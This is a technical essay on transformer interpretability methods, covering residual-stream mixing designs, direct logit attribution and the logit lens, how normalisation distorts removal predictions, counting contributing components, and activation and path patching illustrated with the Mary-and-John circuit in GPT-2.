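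Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, measured how one of these models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, uses its four streams. A typical attention layer or MLP drew mainly on about two of them, though not the same two throughout the model. In layers 22 to 42 the streams hardly mixed. Switching off the mixing there raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by only 1.9%, while switching it off in the first 22 layers raised it by 41%. Replacing each mixing matrix in those first 22 layers with its average over many tokens raised perplexity by just 0.2%.

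The last figure is encouraging for circuit analysis because it suggests that one could treat the mixing matrices as constants, so that only the $p$ and $q$ weights would vary with the token. But Zhao and colleagues measured average performance on general text and six benchmarks, and a particular circuit could still change a lot when average performance changes little.

Attention Residuals, from the team behind the Kimi models, go further and do away with the running total. The team's complaint about the plain sum, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports, was "dilution": as layers accumulate, each output becomes a smaller share of the whole. In the new design every layer forms its own weighted average of the earlier outputs. In the notation of *Depth Memory* (2026), slightly simplified, the input to layer $l$ is

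$$\sum_{i<l} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp\!\big(q_l^{\top}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j<l} \exp\!\big(q_l^{\top}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_j)\big)} .$$

Here $v_0$ is the embedding, the other $v_i$ are the outputs of earlier attention layers and MLPs, and $q_l$ is a vector the model learns for each layer. The weights are positive and add up to one. Suppose the MLP's weights in the toy case are 0.25 for the embedding and 0.75 for the head's term. The neuron received 2 from the embedding and 1 from the head's term before, and now receives 0.25·2 + 0.75·1 = 1.25 in total.

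GPT-2 keeps only the running total of its components' outputs, so its long-range edges are a way of describing the computation, whereas this model stores the earlier outputs separately. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) notes that storing them all takes more memory. A version that uses less memory groups layers into blocks, sums the outputs within each block as usual, and learns weights only for the block totals and the unfinished block. Components in the same finished block then share one weight at each later reader.

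The weights create a new dependence between edges. They come from a softmax over all the earlier outputs, so changing one output also changes the weights on the others. As with attention patterns, the sum is exact given the recorded weights, but those weights may shift if a term changes.

Large models already use this design. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026 and describes it on its Kimi blog as built on Attention Residuals. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) also lists them among the model's parts. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports using the block version, with eight attention layers and MLPs per block. For these models and for DeepSeek-V4, simply adding up the components' outputs would give the wrong total, so an analysis has to record the weights on each text first.

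## Dividing an output among the components, and the effect of normalisation

Of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, 157 lead directly to the output. These are the easiest to measure because only the final normalisation and the unembedding come between a component's term and the logits. Direct logit attribution assigns each of these edges a number, and the numbers add up to the model's score.

Researchers usually apply it to the difference between two logits, such as "Mary" minus "John". Under the softmax, the ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on that difference:

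$$\log \frac{p_A}{p_B} = \ell_A - \ell_B .$$

Adding the same constant to every logit changes no probability, so part of any single logit may not affect the prediction. Taking the difference between two logits cancels that part.

### Direct logit attribution

The unembedding matrix has one row per token. Let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the rows for tokens A and B, and let the final stream $x$ be the sum of the terms $t_i$. Without normalisation, the logit difference between A and B would be $(u_A - u_B)\cdot x = \sum_i (u_A - u_B)\cdot t_i$, with one contribution from each term.

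Llama and many other recent models use a simple kind of normalisation called RMSNorm. It divides the stream by its root mean square,

$$\rho(x) = \sqrt{\frac{x_1^2 + \cdots + x_d^2}{d}} ,$$

and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. Multiplying the coordinates of $u_A - u_B$ by the gains instead gives the output direction $w$, and

$$\ell_A - \ell_B = \frac{w\cdot x}{\rho(x)} = \sum_i \frac{w\cdot t_i}{\rho(x)} .$$

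A component's share is the projection of its term onto the output direction, divided by the scale of the final stream. A positive share favours token A and a negative one favours token B.

In the toy case, let the output direction be (1, 1). The final stream is (3, 4) and its scale is $\sqrt{25/2} \approx 3.54$, so the logit difference is 7/3.54 = 1.98. The embedding (1, 0) has a projection of 1 and a share of 1/3.54 = 0.28. The head's term (2, 1) and the MLP's term (0, 3) each have a projection of 3 and a share of 0.85. The three shares add up to the logit difference of 1.98.

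These shares cover direct effects only. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method misses a component's effects through later layers, so it reveals little about early layers. A component also has no direct share in the logits at any position but its own. The previous-token head behind an induction head would get no credit for the prediction at the second "Durs", since it made its essential contribution at an earlier position.

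### The logit lens

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the stream at an earlier layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. It projects the sum of all the terms added so far onto the output direction, whereas direct logit attribution projects one term at a time.

The toy stream goes through (1, 0), (3, 1) and (3, 4), and the logit lens gives logits of 1.41, 1.79 and 1.98. The running totals of the shares from direct logit attribution are 0.28, 1.13 and 1.98. The two methods agree only at the end, because the logit lens computes a new scale for each partial sum, while direct logit attribution uses the final scale throughout. The embedding alone has a small norm, so the logit lens scales it up.

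A middle layer can contain the relevant information and still give a low reading, because the unembedding is fitted to the final stream and earlier layers may represent the same information along other directions. Oskin used the unembedding to score what mid-stack components write, and scored the later components that read this output using their own layer's representation of tokens. The correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.02. When both sides were scored using the later component's representation, it was +0.28. The tuned lens, a later variant, trains a correction for each layer to reduce this mismatch.

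### Why normalisation spoils predictions of removal

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which has four steps:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta .$$

1. Subtract the mean $\mu$ of the vector's coordinates from each of them. This is a multiplication by a fixed matrix, so it is linear.
2. Divide by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the coordinates.
3. Multiply each coordinate by its gain $\gamma$, which is also linear.
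4. Add a constant vector $\beta$.

Software can merge the first, third and fourth steps into the neighbouring weights before running the model. Only the division has to happen while the model runs, as Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, explain. For LayerNorm, the formula for a share is therefore the same as before, with $\sigma$ in place of $\rho$, the centring merged into $w$, and an extra constant from $\beta$ that belongs to no component. (The toy case uses RMSNorm because LayerNorm is degenerate on a stream two numbers wide. Centring leaves a vector of the form $(a, -a)$, and dividing by $\sigma$ then turns it into (1, −1) or (−1, 1) whatever its size.)

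The division is a problem because the scale depends on every term. Removing the MLP's term from the toy stream leaves (3, 1), which has a scale of $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ and gives a logit difference of 4/2.24 = 1.79. The MLP's share was 0.85, but removing its term lowered the logit difference by only 0.19.

For any term $t$, with the other terms unchanged, the fall in the logit difference is

$$\frac{w\cdot t}{\rho(x)} \;-\; w\cdot(x-t)\left(\frac{1}{\rho(x-t)} - \frac{1}{\rho(x)}\right).$$

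The first part is the share, and the second is what the remaining terms gain when the scale shrinks. In the toy case, that gain is 4 × (0.447 − 0.283) = 0.66. The same calculation gives a loss of 0.19 for the head's term and 0.08 for the embedding. The three losses total 0.46, less than a quarter of the 1.98 that the model computed.

Both figures for the MLP are correct, but they measure different things. The share of 0.85 is how much of the computed value came from the MLP's vector. It is exact and uses the recorded scale, which researchers call "frozen". The loss of 0.19 is how much the output would drop without that vector, which requires computing a new scale. A component's share reliably predicts the effect of removing it only if the removal hardly changes the scale.

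A component can affect the output even when its share is zero. If the toy output direction were (1, 0), the MLP's term would have a projection of 0. Removing it would still raise the logit difference from 3/3.54 = 0.85 to 3/2.24 = 1.34, because the term makes the stream longer and so increases the number that normalisation divides by.

Every attention layer and MLP has its own normalisation step, so the same qualification applies to the virtual weights of the previous section. Suppose the head's term is (3, 2) and its virtual weight to the neuron is 0. Without normalisation, the neuron receives 2 from the embedding whether or not the head is present. With normalisation, it receives 2/3.16 = 0.63 when the head is present and 2/0.71 = 2.83 when it is absent. The head therefore has a strong effect on the neuron despite having no linear connection to it. Baroni and colleagues point out that,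 in whole models, each component affects almost every later one through the scale. Elhage and colleagues had said that LayerNorm merges into the adjacent weights "up to a variable scaling", and that scaling is the source of these effects.

### Normalising a block's output or the stream itself

GPT-2 normalises the input to each component and leaves the stream itself as a plain sum. According to Oskin, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 normalise the output of each block (an attention layer or MLP) before adding it to the stream. The final stream is still an exact sum, with one normalised term per block, but splitting a block's term into heads or neurons involves a scale that they all share.

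Suppose an attention layer has two heads with outputs (3, 0) and (0, 4). Normalisation divides their sum by its scale, 3.54, so the first head adds (0.85, 0) to the stream. Without the second head, the scale would be 2.12 and the first head would add (1.41, 0), even though its own output is the same. What a head adds to the stream therefore depends on the other heads in its layer. Oskin handles this by freezing each block's scale at its recorded value, as for the final normalisation.

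The original transformer of 2017 normalised the stream itself after every addition. With RMSNorm, gains of 1, one attention layer with output $a$ and one MLP with output $m$, the final stream would be

$$\frac{(x_0 + a)/\rho_1 + m}{\rho_2} = \frac{x_0}{\rho_1\rho_2} + \frac{a}{\rho_1\rho_2} + \frac{m}{\rho_2} .$$

Every term now has a weight that depends on the text, and the model divides early terms more often than late ones. As with hyper-connections, an analyst who records these weights can still split the output exactly among the components.

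### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If the scale is the problem, one can try to remove it. Stefan Heimersheim's 2024 workshop paper, *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, presents a way to do this. Baroni and colleagues, including Heimersheim, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2.

Researchers replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant, its average over a batch of text, which made the step linear. Doing this everywhere at once ruins the model, so they removed one normalisation step at a time and trained the model for a while after each removal to let it adapt. They started with the MLPs, layer by layer, then moved to the attention layers and finally the last normalisation. An extra penalty during training encouraged the stream to have a similar scale at every position. The process took 300 training steps for the smallest model and 800 for the largest.

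The table gives the resulting loss (average prediction error in nats, so lower is better) on filtered text from the Pile, a public dataset. The middle column shows a control model that had the same amount of training but kept its LayerNorm.

| Model | Original | Trained further with LayerNorm | Without LayerNorm | Gap to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 0.086 |
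| GPT-2 medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 0.025 |

A loss gap of 0.086 means perplexity is about 9% higher. Some of the gap comes from the extra training, which used a different collection of text. For GPT-2 large, this training accounts for nearly all of the gap. Longer training didn't close the remaining gap to the control. The filter also affects the results, since it drops passages with tokens that don't occur in the training text. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm has an average loss of 130 because it is extremely overconfident on a few passages. Its median loss there is 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01.

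Baroni and colleagues then compared each head's share of the correct token's logit with the effect of subtracting that head's term from the final stream and computing a new scale. In the original GPT-2 small, the average gap between the two was 49% of the average effect. In the model without LayerNorm, it was necessarily zero, because the two quantities are the same when the final step is linear. The 49% gap measures the error of using shares computed with a frozen scale to predict the effect of removing heads in an ordinary model.

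But that figure is for single logits and may overstate the error in the difference between two tokens' logits. In Oskin's sample, GPT-2's logit for the predicted token was typically about −78. If most of that came from the scaled stream, a 1% change in scale would change the logit by nearly 0.8, and most of that change would be common to all tokens.

The models without LayerNorm also confirm that GPT-2 uses the scale to lower its confidence. A few "confidence neurons" in the last MLP have large output weights but push all the logits by about the same amount, which on its own has no effect on the probabilities. Like the toy MLP with an output direction of (1, 0), they lengthen the stream, and normalisation then shrinks the differences between the logits. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activity of the top three such neurons in GPT-2 medium with its average, one neuron at a time. Loss rose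 in the original model but didn't change in the one without LayerNorm. The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident, with an average entropy (a measure of how spread out the predictions are) of 2.53, against 2.86 in the original.

Baroni and colleagues show that GPT-2 can learn to do nearly as well without LayerNorm, but their conclusion that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling" is too strong for the original model, which is the one people want to explain. The original has neurons that depend on LayerNorm, and the retrained model differs in other ways too. For instance, the stream at the first token grows to a length of about 3,600 in the original GPT-2 medium, but stays between about 300 and 500 without LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues also advise caution in using the retrained models as stand-ins for the originals.

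A linear normalisation step does not make every approximation accurate. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, was no more accurate on the models without LayerNorm. The attention softmax and the MLPs in those models are still nonlinear.

### Which heads write an answer learned from examples

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) shows how direct logit attribution can be useful. The prompt contained twelve sentences, each followed by an arrow and a made-up label. Labels such as "foo" and "bar" stood for two classes, for example pleasant and unpleasant events. The model then had to label a thirteenth sentence. The three main models were Qwen3-4B-Base, SmolLM3-3B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B, which all use RMSNorm. The results below are for the first two.

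Gao and Gao used the formula above to divide the margin (the logit of the correct label minus that of the other) among all heads and MLPs. The shares summed to within about 0.05 nats of the model's margin on average, which checks that no contribution was left out. In Qwen the margin was 0.68. The heads in layers 30 to 35 contributed 0.66 and those in layers 21 to 29 added 0.14, while the late MLPs subtracted 0.11.

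They also replaced the thirteenth sentence with one from the other class, which swung Qwen's margin by −1.33. Fourteen heads carried half of this swing and 46 carried 80% of it. In SmolLM3 the numbers were eight and 45. Since Qwen has 1,152 heads and SmolLM3 has 576, half the swing came from a little over 1% of the heads in both. No head in Qwen contributed more than 0.2 nats, so the answer is a sum of many small pushes. (Strictly, the two prompts have different scales, so a head's share can change a little even if its term doesn't.)

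Those fourteen heads are the last to write the answer, but it comes from other heads, mostly in layers 21 to 29, which find the examples whose class matches the new sentence and copy their labels. Gao and Gao, who call these heads readers, transferred the output of twenty of them from a prompt with one example changed to the other class. Only about a third of the effect reached the logits directly. Late heads and late MLPs passed on the rest, which direct logit attribution assigns to them.

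Gao and Gao also used the shares to predict that knocking out the seven late heads with the largest shares would reduce the 0.68 margin by 0.3 to 0.5. The margin fell by 0.16, with an interval that included zero. They say that the decomposition is an accounting identity and does not test whether their circuit is faithful.

### Counting with signs or without

The number of components a prediction depends on varies with the counting method, because the components' shares can be positive or negative and largely cancel. Oskin counts single MLP neurons and attention channels, where a channel is one of the 64 numbers that a GPT-2 head computes before its output matrix. A model the size of GPT-2 small has 46,080 of these components. For each prediction, Oskin measures the predicted token's logit relative to the average logit over the vocabulary, computes every component's share of it, and counts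 how many of the largest shares are needed to reach 90% of the total.

The number of components needed to account for 90% of an output depends on how the total is defined. Suppose five components contribute 6, 5, 4, −5 and −7. Their signed sum is 3, and the first component alone exceeds 90% of that. The positive contributions add up to 15, and all three are needed to reach 90%. The absolute values add up to 27, and all five are needed.

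The gap is large in real models. Oskin trained a baseline with GPT-2 small's architecture and measured 115 of its confident predictions. The median count was 53 when the shares kept their signs, 11,974 when only positive shares were included, and 23,971 when absolute values were used. In magnitude, the negative shares added up to about twenty times the signed sum. In twelve models that other groups had trained, the signed count ranged from 31 to 330 and the absolute count from 3,291 to 210,394.

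Oskin calls the absolute count wrong, and one argument for this is that the signed sum doesn't depend on how finely one divides the model. If a head with a share of 1 is split into two channels with shares of 5 and −4, the signed sum is still 1, but the absolute total rises from 1 to 9. Attention channels are especially arbitrary units because the 64 numbers inside a head, like the stream, have no preferred axes. A count that grows with every such subdivision reflects the chosen units as much as the prediction. The signed count also depends on the units, falling from 53 to 24 when Oskin counts whole heads.

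But the signed count also has a weakness. If the negative shares come to twenty times the signed sum, the positive ones come to about 21 times. The 53 components then hold 90% of the signed sum but only about 4% of the total of the positive shares. This arithmetic doesn't establish that they cause the prediction, because thousands of other positive shares could have taken their place if different components had been paired with the negative ones. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the signed count is justified.

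Oskin first tested whether the negative shares form a mechanism that suppresses particular tokens, using a hundred pairs of positions per model. The positions in each pair shared their last four tokens but led to different confident predictions, so each pair had a token that won at one position and lost at the other. Where that token lost, its negative shares were similar to those of another plausible candidate that nobody would expect the model to be suppressing. The ratio of negative to positive shares differed by at most 0.02 between the two tokens, and removing the eight most negative components helped both about equally. Most of the negative contribution is therefore not specific to the losing token.

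This doesn't hold for every behaviour. Gao and Gao found about two dozen heads in Qwen that write against whichever label came last in the prompt. Ablating them raised the margin by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for random heads from the same layers. On that task, a signed count would classify a real part of the mechanism as cancellation.

Oskin next tested the shares by removing the components with the largest ones at the position of the prediction and running the model again. In the baseline, he typically had to remove thirteen to change the predicted token, while removing the same number of random components rarely changed it. This is good evidence that ranking components by share identifies ones that matter. But the shares were a poor guide to the size of the effect. The predicted token's logit fell by only 42 to 50% of the sum of the removed shares, mainly because the remaining components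 responded to the change.

The normalisation scale also affects this measurement. Removing components shortens the residual vector, so the final normalisation enlarges all the logits together. Oskin therefore recommends measuring damage by the logit's margin over its strongest rival. In GPT-2, the raw logit and the margin changed in opposite directions in 39% of cases at the typical number of removals.

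Finally, Oskin searched for small sets of components that are sufficient to produce the model's prediction. The search keeps some components at the position of the prediction, sets all the others there to zero, recomputes the kept ones, and checks whether the model still predicts the same token. The baseline needed a median of eight components. The table compares the counts for some of the models.

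| Model | Signed count | Absolute count | Removals needed to change the token | Smallest sufficient set found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's baseline | 53 | 23,971 | 13 | 8 |
| GPT-2 small | 81 | 21,390 | 12 | 6 |
| OPT 125M | 31 | 3,291 | 6 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 162 | 122,212 | 14 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 330 | 194,783 | 34 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 191 | 210,394 | 9 | 2 |

Random sets of the same size never reproduced the token in any model, which rules out the possibility that any few components would suffice once the competing components are removed. Oskin also excluded the predictions that the token embedding alone could make (12% in the baseline). In a separate search, filling the emptied position with a linear estimate of each layer's usual output gave sets of about the same size as filling it with zeros.

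Even so, the "two components" result is much weaker than it sounds. The model still runs normally on the rest of the text, so any attention channels in the set can draw on everything it has computed at earlier positions. The search is given the answer in advance and checks against it at every step. It failed on 28 of 60 predictions in Qwen2.5 7B, and the table leaves those out. The sufficient sets also aren't unique. Starting the search from a random set led to a different result, and in a fifth of cases the two sets shared no members.

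The sufficient sets also give little support to this way of dividing the output. The eight components with the largest shares, when left alone, reproduced the baseline's token only 7% of the time. A component with a large share pushed the output towards the token in the full model, where thousands of other components had shaped its input. Without them, it may no longer activate.

To include those inputs, Oskin traced each component back to the ones that drive it, again using signed contributions, and repeated this until no new components appeared. The resulting set had 984 components in GPT-2 small and 11,114 in Mistral 7B, about 2% of each model. Removing it changed the prediction almost every time. So the claim that a few dozen components decide a token holds for direct contributions to the output, but the number rises to hundreds or thousands if we include the components they depend on.

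Oskin attributes most of the remaining activity to maintaining the stream. A fixed linear map, trained to predict a layer's update from the stream that enters it, accounts for 74% of the update in the baseline. That figure is a ratio of lengths, and it would be about 55% using squared lengths, the usual measure of variance explained. A linear map can also capture useful computation, so a good fit doesn't show that this activity is unrelated to the model's prediction.

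### Why probabilities do not divide the same way

Logits can be divided among components because the unembedding is linear and the frozen scale is a constant. Probabilities can't be divided the same way, since the softmax that produces them isn't linear. If the toy model has only two possible tokens, token A's probability is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is A's logit minus the other token's, and it is 0.5 when $z$ is 0.

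With the scale frozen, adding the embedding's share of 0.28 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.57. Adding the head's 0.85 then raises it to 0.76, and adding the MLP's 0.85 raises it to 0.88. The head is credited with 0.19 and the MLP with 0.12, although their shares are equal. If the MLP is added before the head, these credits swap. A component's contribution to a probability depends on what the others have already added, so any division of the probability depends on the order.

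The layers of a transformer do have an order, and Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, uses it. The method starts from a baseline vector (by default the average over the positions in the text) and moves in straight lines through the streams at a chosen series of layers, ending at the final one. Along each line it adds up the small changes in the probability $f$ that the final normalisation and unembedding assign to the target token. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, each line contributes the difference between its endpoints:

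$$\int_0^1 \nabla f\big(h_{j-1} + a(h_j - h_{j-1})\big)\cdot (h_j - h_{j-1})\,da = f(h_j) - f(h_{j-1}) .$$

These differences sum to exactly the total change in probability, because the intermediate terms cancel. The method recomputes the normalisation scale at every point, so the scale does not need to be frozen.

Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct split "Hanoi" into two tokens in the answer "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi". For the second token, "anoi", the method attributed 0.03 to everything up to layer 12, about 0.39 to layers 13 to 15 together, and 0.59 to layer 16. For the word "capital", it attributed 0.96 to everything up to layer 12. Layer 14 contributed −0.08, which layer 15 offset.

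The equation also shows that the method adds less than its name suggests, because the integral drops out and leaves only the change in the logit lens's probability from one chosen layer to the next. In the toy case, the lens gives token A probabilities of 0.80, 0.86 and 0.88, so from the embedding onwards the head gets 0.05 and the MLP 0.02. Nguyen acknowledges that the identity is elementary and values the method for its exact sum. However, the sum divides the probability among layers rather than among heads and MLPs, and leaving out a layer shifts its credit to the next one in the series.

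The logit lens's main weakness also remains, since a layer gets credit only for information the unembedding can already decode, and not for information that later layers turn into a prediction. Nguyen proposes checking the results by testing whether ablating the layers with the most credit harms the prediction more than ablating other layers, but has not yet reported such a test.

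## Removing, replacing and adding single terms

A component's share of the logits describes a run that has already finished. To find out how the model would behave without the component, researchers change its term and run the model again. Because the stream is a sum, they can do this for one edge at a time. Let $z_{\text{old}}$ be the term that a component (the sender) added on the original text, and $z_{\text{new}}$ its replacement. They change one reader's input from $x$ to

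$$x - z_{\text{old}} + z_{\text{new}}$$

and leave every other reader's input alone. This is the simplest case of path patching. Activation patching instead replaces the term in the stream itself, so that all later readers receive the new one.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

In the toy case, the head's term (2, 1) goes to both the MLP and the output. Suppose the head outputs (1, 1) on some other text. If only the MLP receives the new term, its input changes from (3, 1) to (2, 1). Its neuron then receives 2·2 − 3·1 = 1, and the MLP outputs (0, 1) instead of (0, 3). The table shows all four combinations of old and new terms for the MLP and the output, again with (1, 1) as the output direction.

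| Reader of the new term | MLP's term | Final stream | Logit difference without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 3) | (3, 4) | 7 | 1.98 |
| Output only | (0, 3) | (2, 4) | 6 | 1.90 |
| MLP only | (0, 1) | (3, 2) | 5 | 1.96 |
| Both | (0, 1) | (2, 2) | 4 | 2.00 |

The direct effect of the replacement is the change through the head's own edge to the output, with the MLP's term held fixed. Without normalisation, this is a fall of 1. The indirect effect is the change through the MLP alone, a fall of 2. The total effect, when the output receives the head's new term and the MLP also responds to it, is a fall of 3. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because the final stream is a sum and projecting it is linear.

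Normalisation breaks this rule. In the last column, the direct and indirect effects each lower the logit difference slightly, but the total effect raises it. An analyst can restore the simple arithmetic by freezing the scale at 3.54, but the result no longer describes what the model would do.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a practical reason for separating a component's direct effect on the output from its effect through later components. Component A may influence the output only through a later component B, or it may influence the output directly while B, which also takes in A's term, boosts or cancels it. Replacing whole components can give the same results in both cases. Replacing A's term only on its edge to the output distinguishes them, because this changes the output only in the second case.

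### What to put in a term's place

Zero ablation measures what happens when a component adds nothing to the residual stream. This is not necessarily a neutral baseline, because during training the model may never have processed a stream without that component's usual contribution. Later components can come to depend on the component's average output as if it were a bias. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice and used averages instead.

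Replacing a term with its average over a set of texts removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant, so the choice of texts determines what the experiment tests. In every Mary-and-John sentence one name occurs twice, so a head that signals the repetition would keep most of its signal if the average came from those sentences. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, none of them repeated. They also averaged only within a template, because the word at a given position can be a verb in one template and a noun in another.

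A term's average can be a value that the term never takes. For example, if a head outputs (2, 0) on half of the texts and (0, 2) on the other half, its average output is (1, 1).

Replacing a component's term with its term from a second text inserts a vector that the component really produces. The replacement tests only the difference between the two texts, so it can be very specific. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest "The Louvre is in" to find the components that handle the landmark, and an Italian version of the sentence to find those that handle the language. Components that treat both texts alike show no effect, even if the model cannot answer without them. The resulting combination may also be unnatural because it mixes terms from two texts, though Heimersheim and Nanda expect this to disturb the model less than ablation does.

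The second run can also use the original text with random noise added to its embeddings. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the results depend heavily on the amount of noise, and that with slightly too little noise the model still gives the right answer.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, compared noise with a second text on GPT-2 small. Their prompts had the form "The organization estimates that 40-", with numbers from 0 to 100, and the model usually continues with another number, often a larger one. They replaced the output of single heads, and then of all heads together, with values from a noisy run or from a prompt with a different number. The table gives the probability that the model continues with a number, which is 88.1% when nobody intervenes. (Head 5.6 is head 6 in layer 5.)

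| Heads replaced | Values from noisy input | Values from another number |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All heads | 26.9% | 88.1% |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues speculate that heads 5.6 and 6.1 help to recognise that the text contains a number, regardless of its value. Noise would destroy that information, but a different number would preserve it. The result fits this idea, but noise also pushes the heads outside their normal range, and without a known correct answer the experiment can't show how much of the damage this causes. The second column is the relevant one for finding which heads use the number's value.

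### Breaking a behaviour and restoring it

Patching can go in either direction between two texts, a clean text on which the model shows the behaviour and a corrupted text. "Noising" puts values from the corrupted run into the clean run to test which ones break the behaviour. "Denoising" puts values from the clean run into the corrupted run to test which ones restore it.

Noising and denoising can find different components. Suppose a behaviour requires both A and B. Noising either one breaks it, so noising finds both. Denoising A alone doesn't restore it because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect because the other still works. So if noising a component has no effect, another component may be doing the same job.

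Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit to show that denoising can miss components that noising finds. The circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit for "Prize" when it detects both words. With random words as the corrupted text, noising finds the head, the neuron and both embeddings, but denoising finds only the neuron. The neuron's clean value was computed from clean versions of everything before it, so restoring that value makes the earlier steps unnecessary.

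The same happens with edges. Restoring the behaviour takes two clean edges, one from "Nobel" to the head and one from "Peace" to the neuron. If everything outside the circuit is corrupted instead, three edges must stay clean, including the one from the head to the neuron. Corrupting everything else is therefore the better way to check that a circuit is complete.

The results also depend on how success is measured. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started, so Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences. But these can mislead when denoising. The corrupted run often strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model will bring the two logits closer together, which looks like partial recovery. Checking each logit separately shows whether this has happened.

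### Path patching in four runs

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to trace the Mary-and-John behaviour back from the output. They chose a sending head and a set of receivers, which could be the queries, keys or values of later heads, or the final residual stream. For each original sentence, they made a second one with three random names, then ran the model four times.

1. Run the model on the new sentence and save the output of every head.
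2. Run it on the original sentence and save these outputs as well.
3. Run it on the original sentence again, with the sending head set to its value from the first run and every other head frozen at its value from the second. Recompute the MLPs and normalisation steps. Save the inputs that the receivers get.
4. Run the original sentence once more with the receivers set to those saved inputs and everything after them recomputed. Compare the logit difference with the original one.

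They averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

The third run blocks every route through another head but leaves routes through MLPs open, so the "direct" effect in this procedure isn't the strict one defined above. In the toy case with the output as receiver, recomputing the MLP gives a final stream of (2, 2) and a fall of 3, whereas the strict direct effect is 1.

For heads near the output, the difference may be small because few MLPs follow them. A head in layer 10 has only two MLPs between itself and the output, counting the one in its own layer. But the circuit also contains a head in layer 0 that influences heads in layer 7, with seven MLPs between them. An arrow between those heads may represent a lot of processing that the diagram leaves out. Leaving it out is reasonable in a study of attention heads, as long as readers don't mistake the arrow for a single edge.

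### The circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences

When Wang and colleagues patched every head's routes to the final stream, five late heads stood out. Replacing the terms of three of them greatly reduced the preference for "Mary", and replacing the other two increased it. The first three, the name movers, gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues multiplied the stream at a name's position after the first MLP by each head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

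Next they patched routes into the name movers' queries and found four heads in layers 7 and 8, which they called S-inhibition heads (S for subject, here "John"). With all four patched, the name movers attended more to the first "John". Patching routes into the values of those four led to heads that detect the repetition, and patching the keys of the induction heads among these led to two previous-token heads. The seven classes are:

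| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Copy the name they attend to into the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
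| Previous-token heads | 2 | Supply the keys that the induction heads need |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name when the usual name movers are missing |

The three head-to-head steps correspond to Q-, V- and K-composition. Elsewhere, induction heads copy the token they attend to, but in this circuit their output mainly helps to mark where the first "John" was.

The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers which name to avoid or which position to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues took these heads' outputs from sentences in which the name, the position or both had changed. This time they replaced the outputs for all readers, because later name movers depend on earlier ones and freezing them would have hidden that. The logit differences were:

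| Name signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Wang and colleagues approximate these values by $2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$, where $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. All six measurements are higher than the formula predicts, by 0.28 on average, so adding a constant would improve the fit. The near-additivity is a finding about this circuit that the architecture doesn't guarantee, because the two signals pass through the name movers' softmax before they reach the output.

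To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over the three-name sentences. The average logit difference fell from 3.56 to about 3.1, or 87% of the full model's value. This percentage measures the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated.

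A smaller circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup heads, the negative name movers and a few others, did even better on this measure. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's. Omitting heads that work against the answer can make up for omitting heads that support it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that errors in opposite directions on different sentences also offset each other, because the measure compares averages over many sentences.

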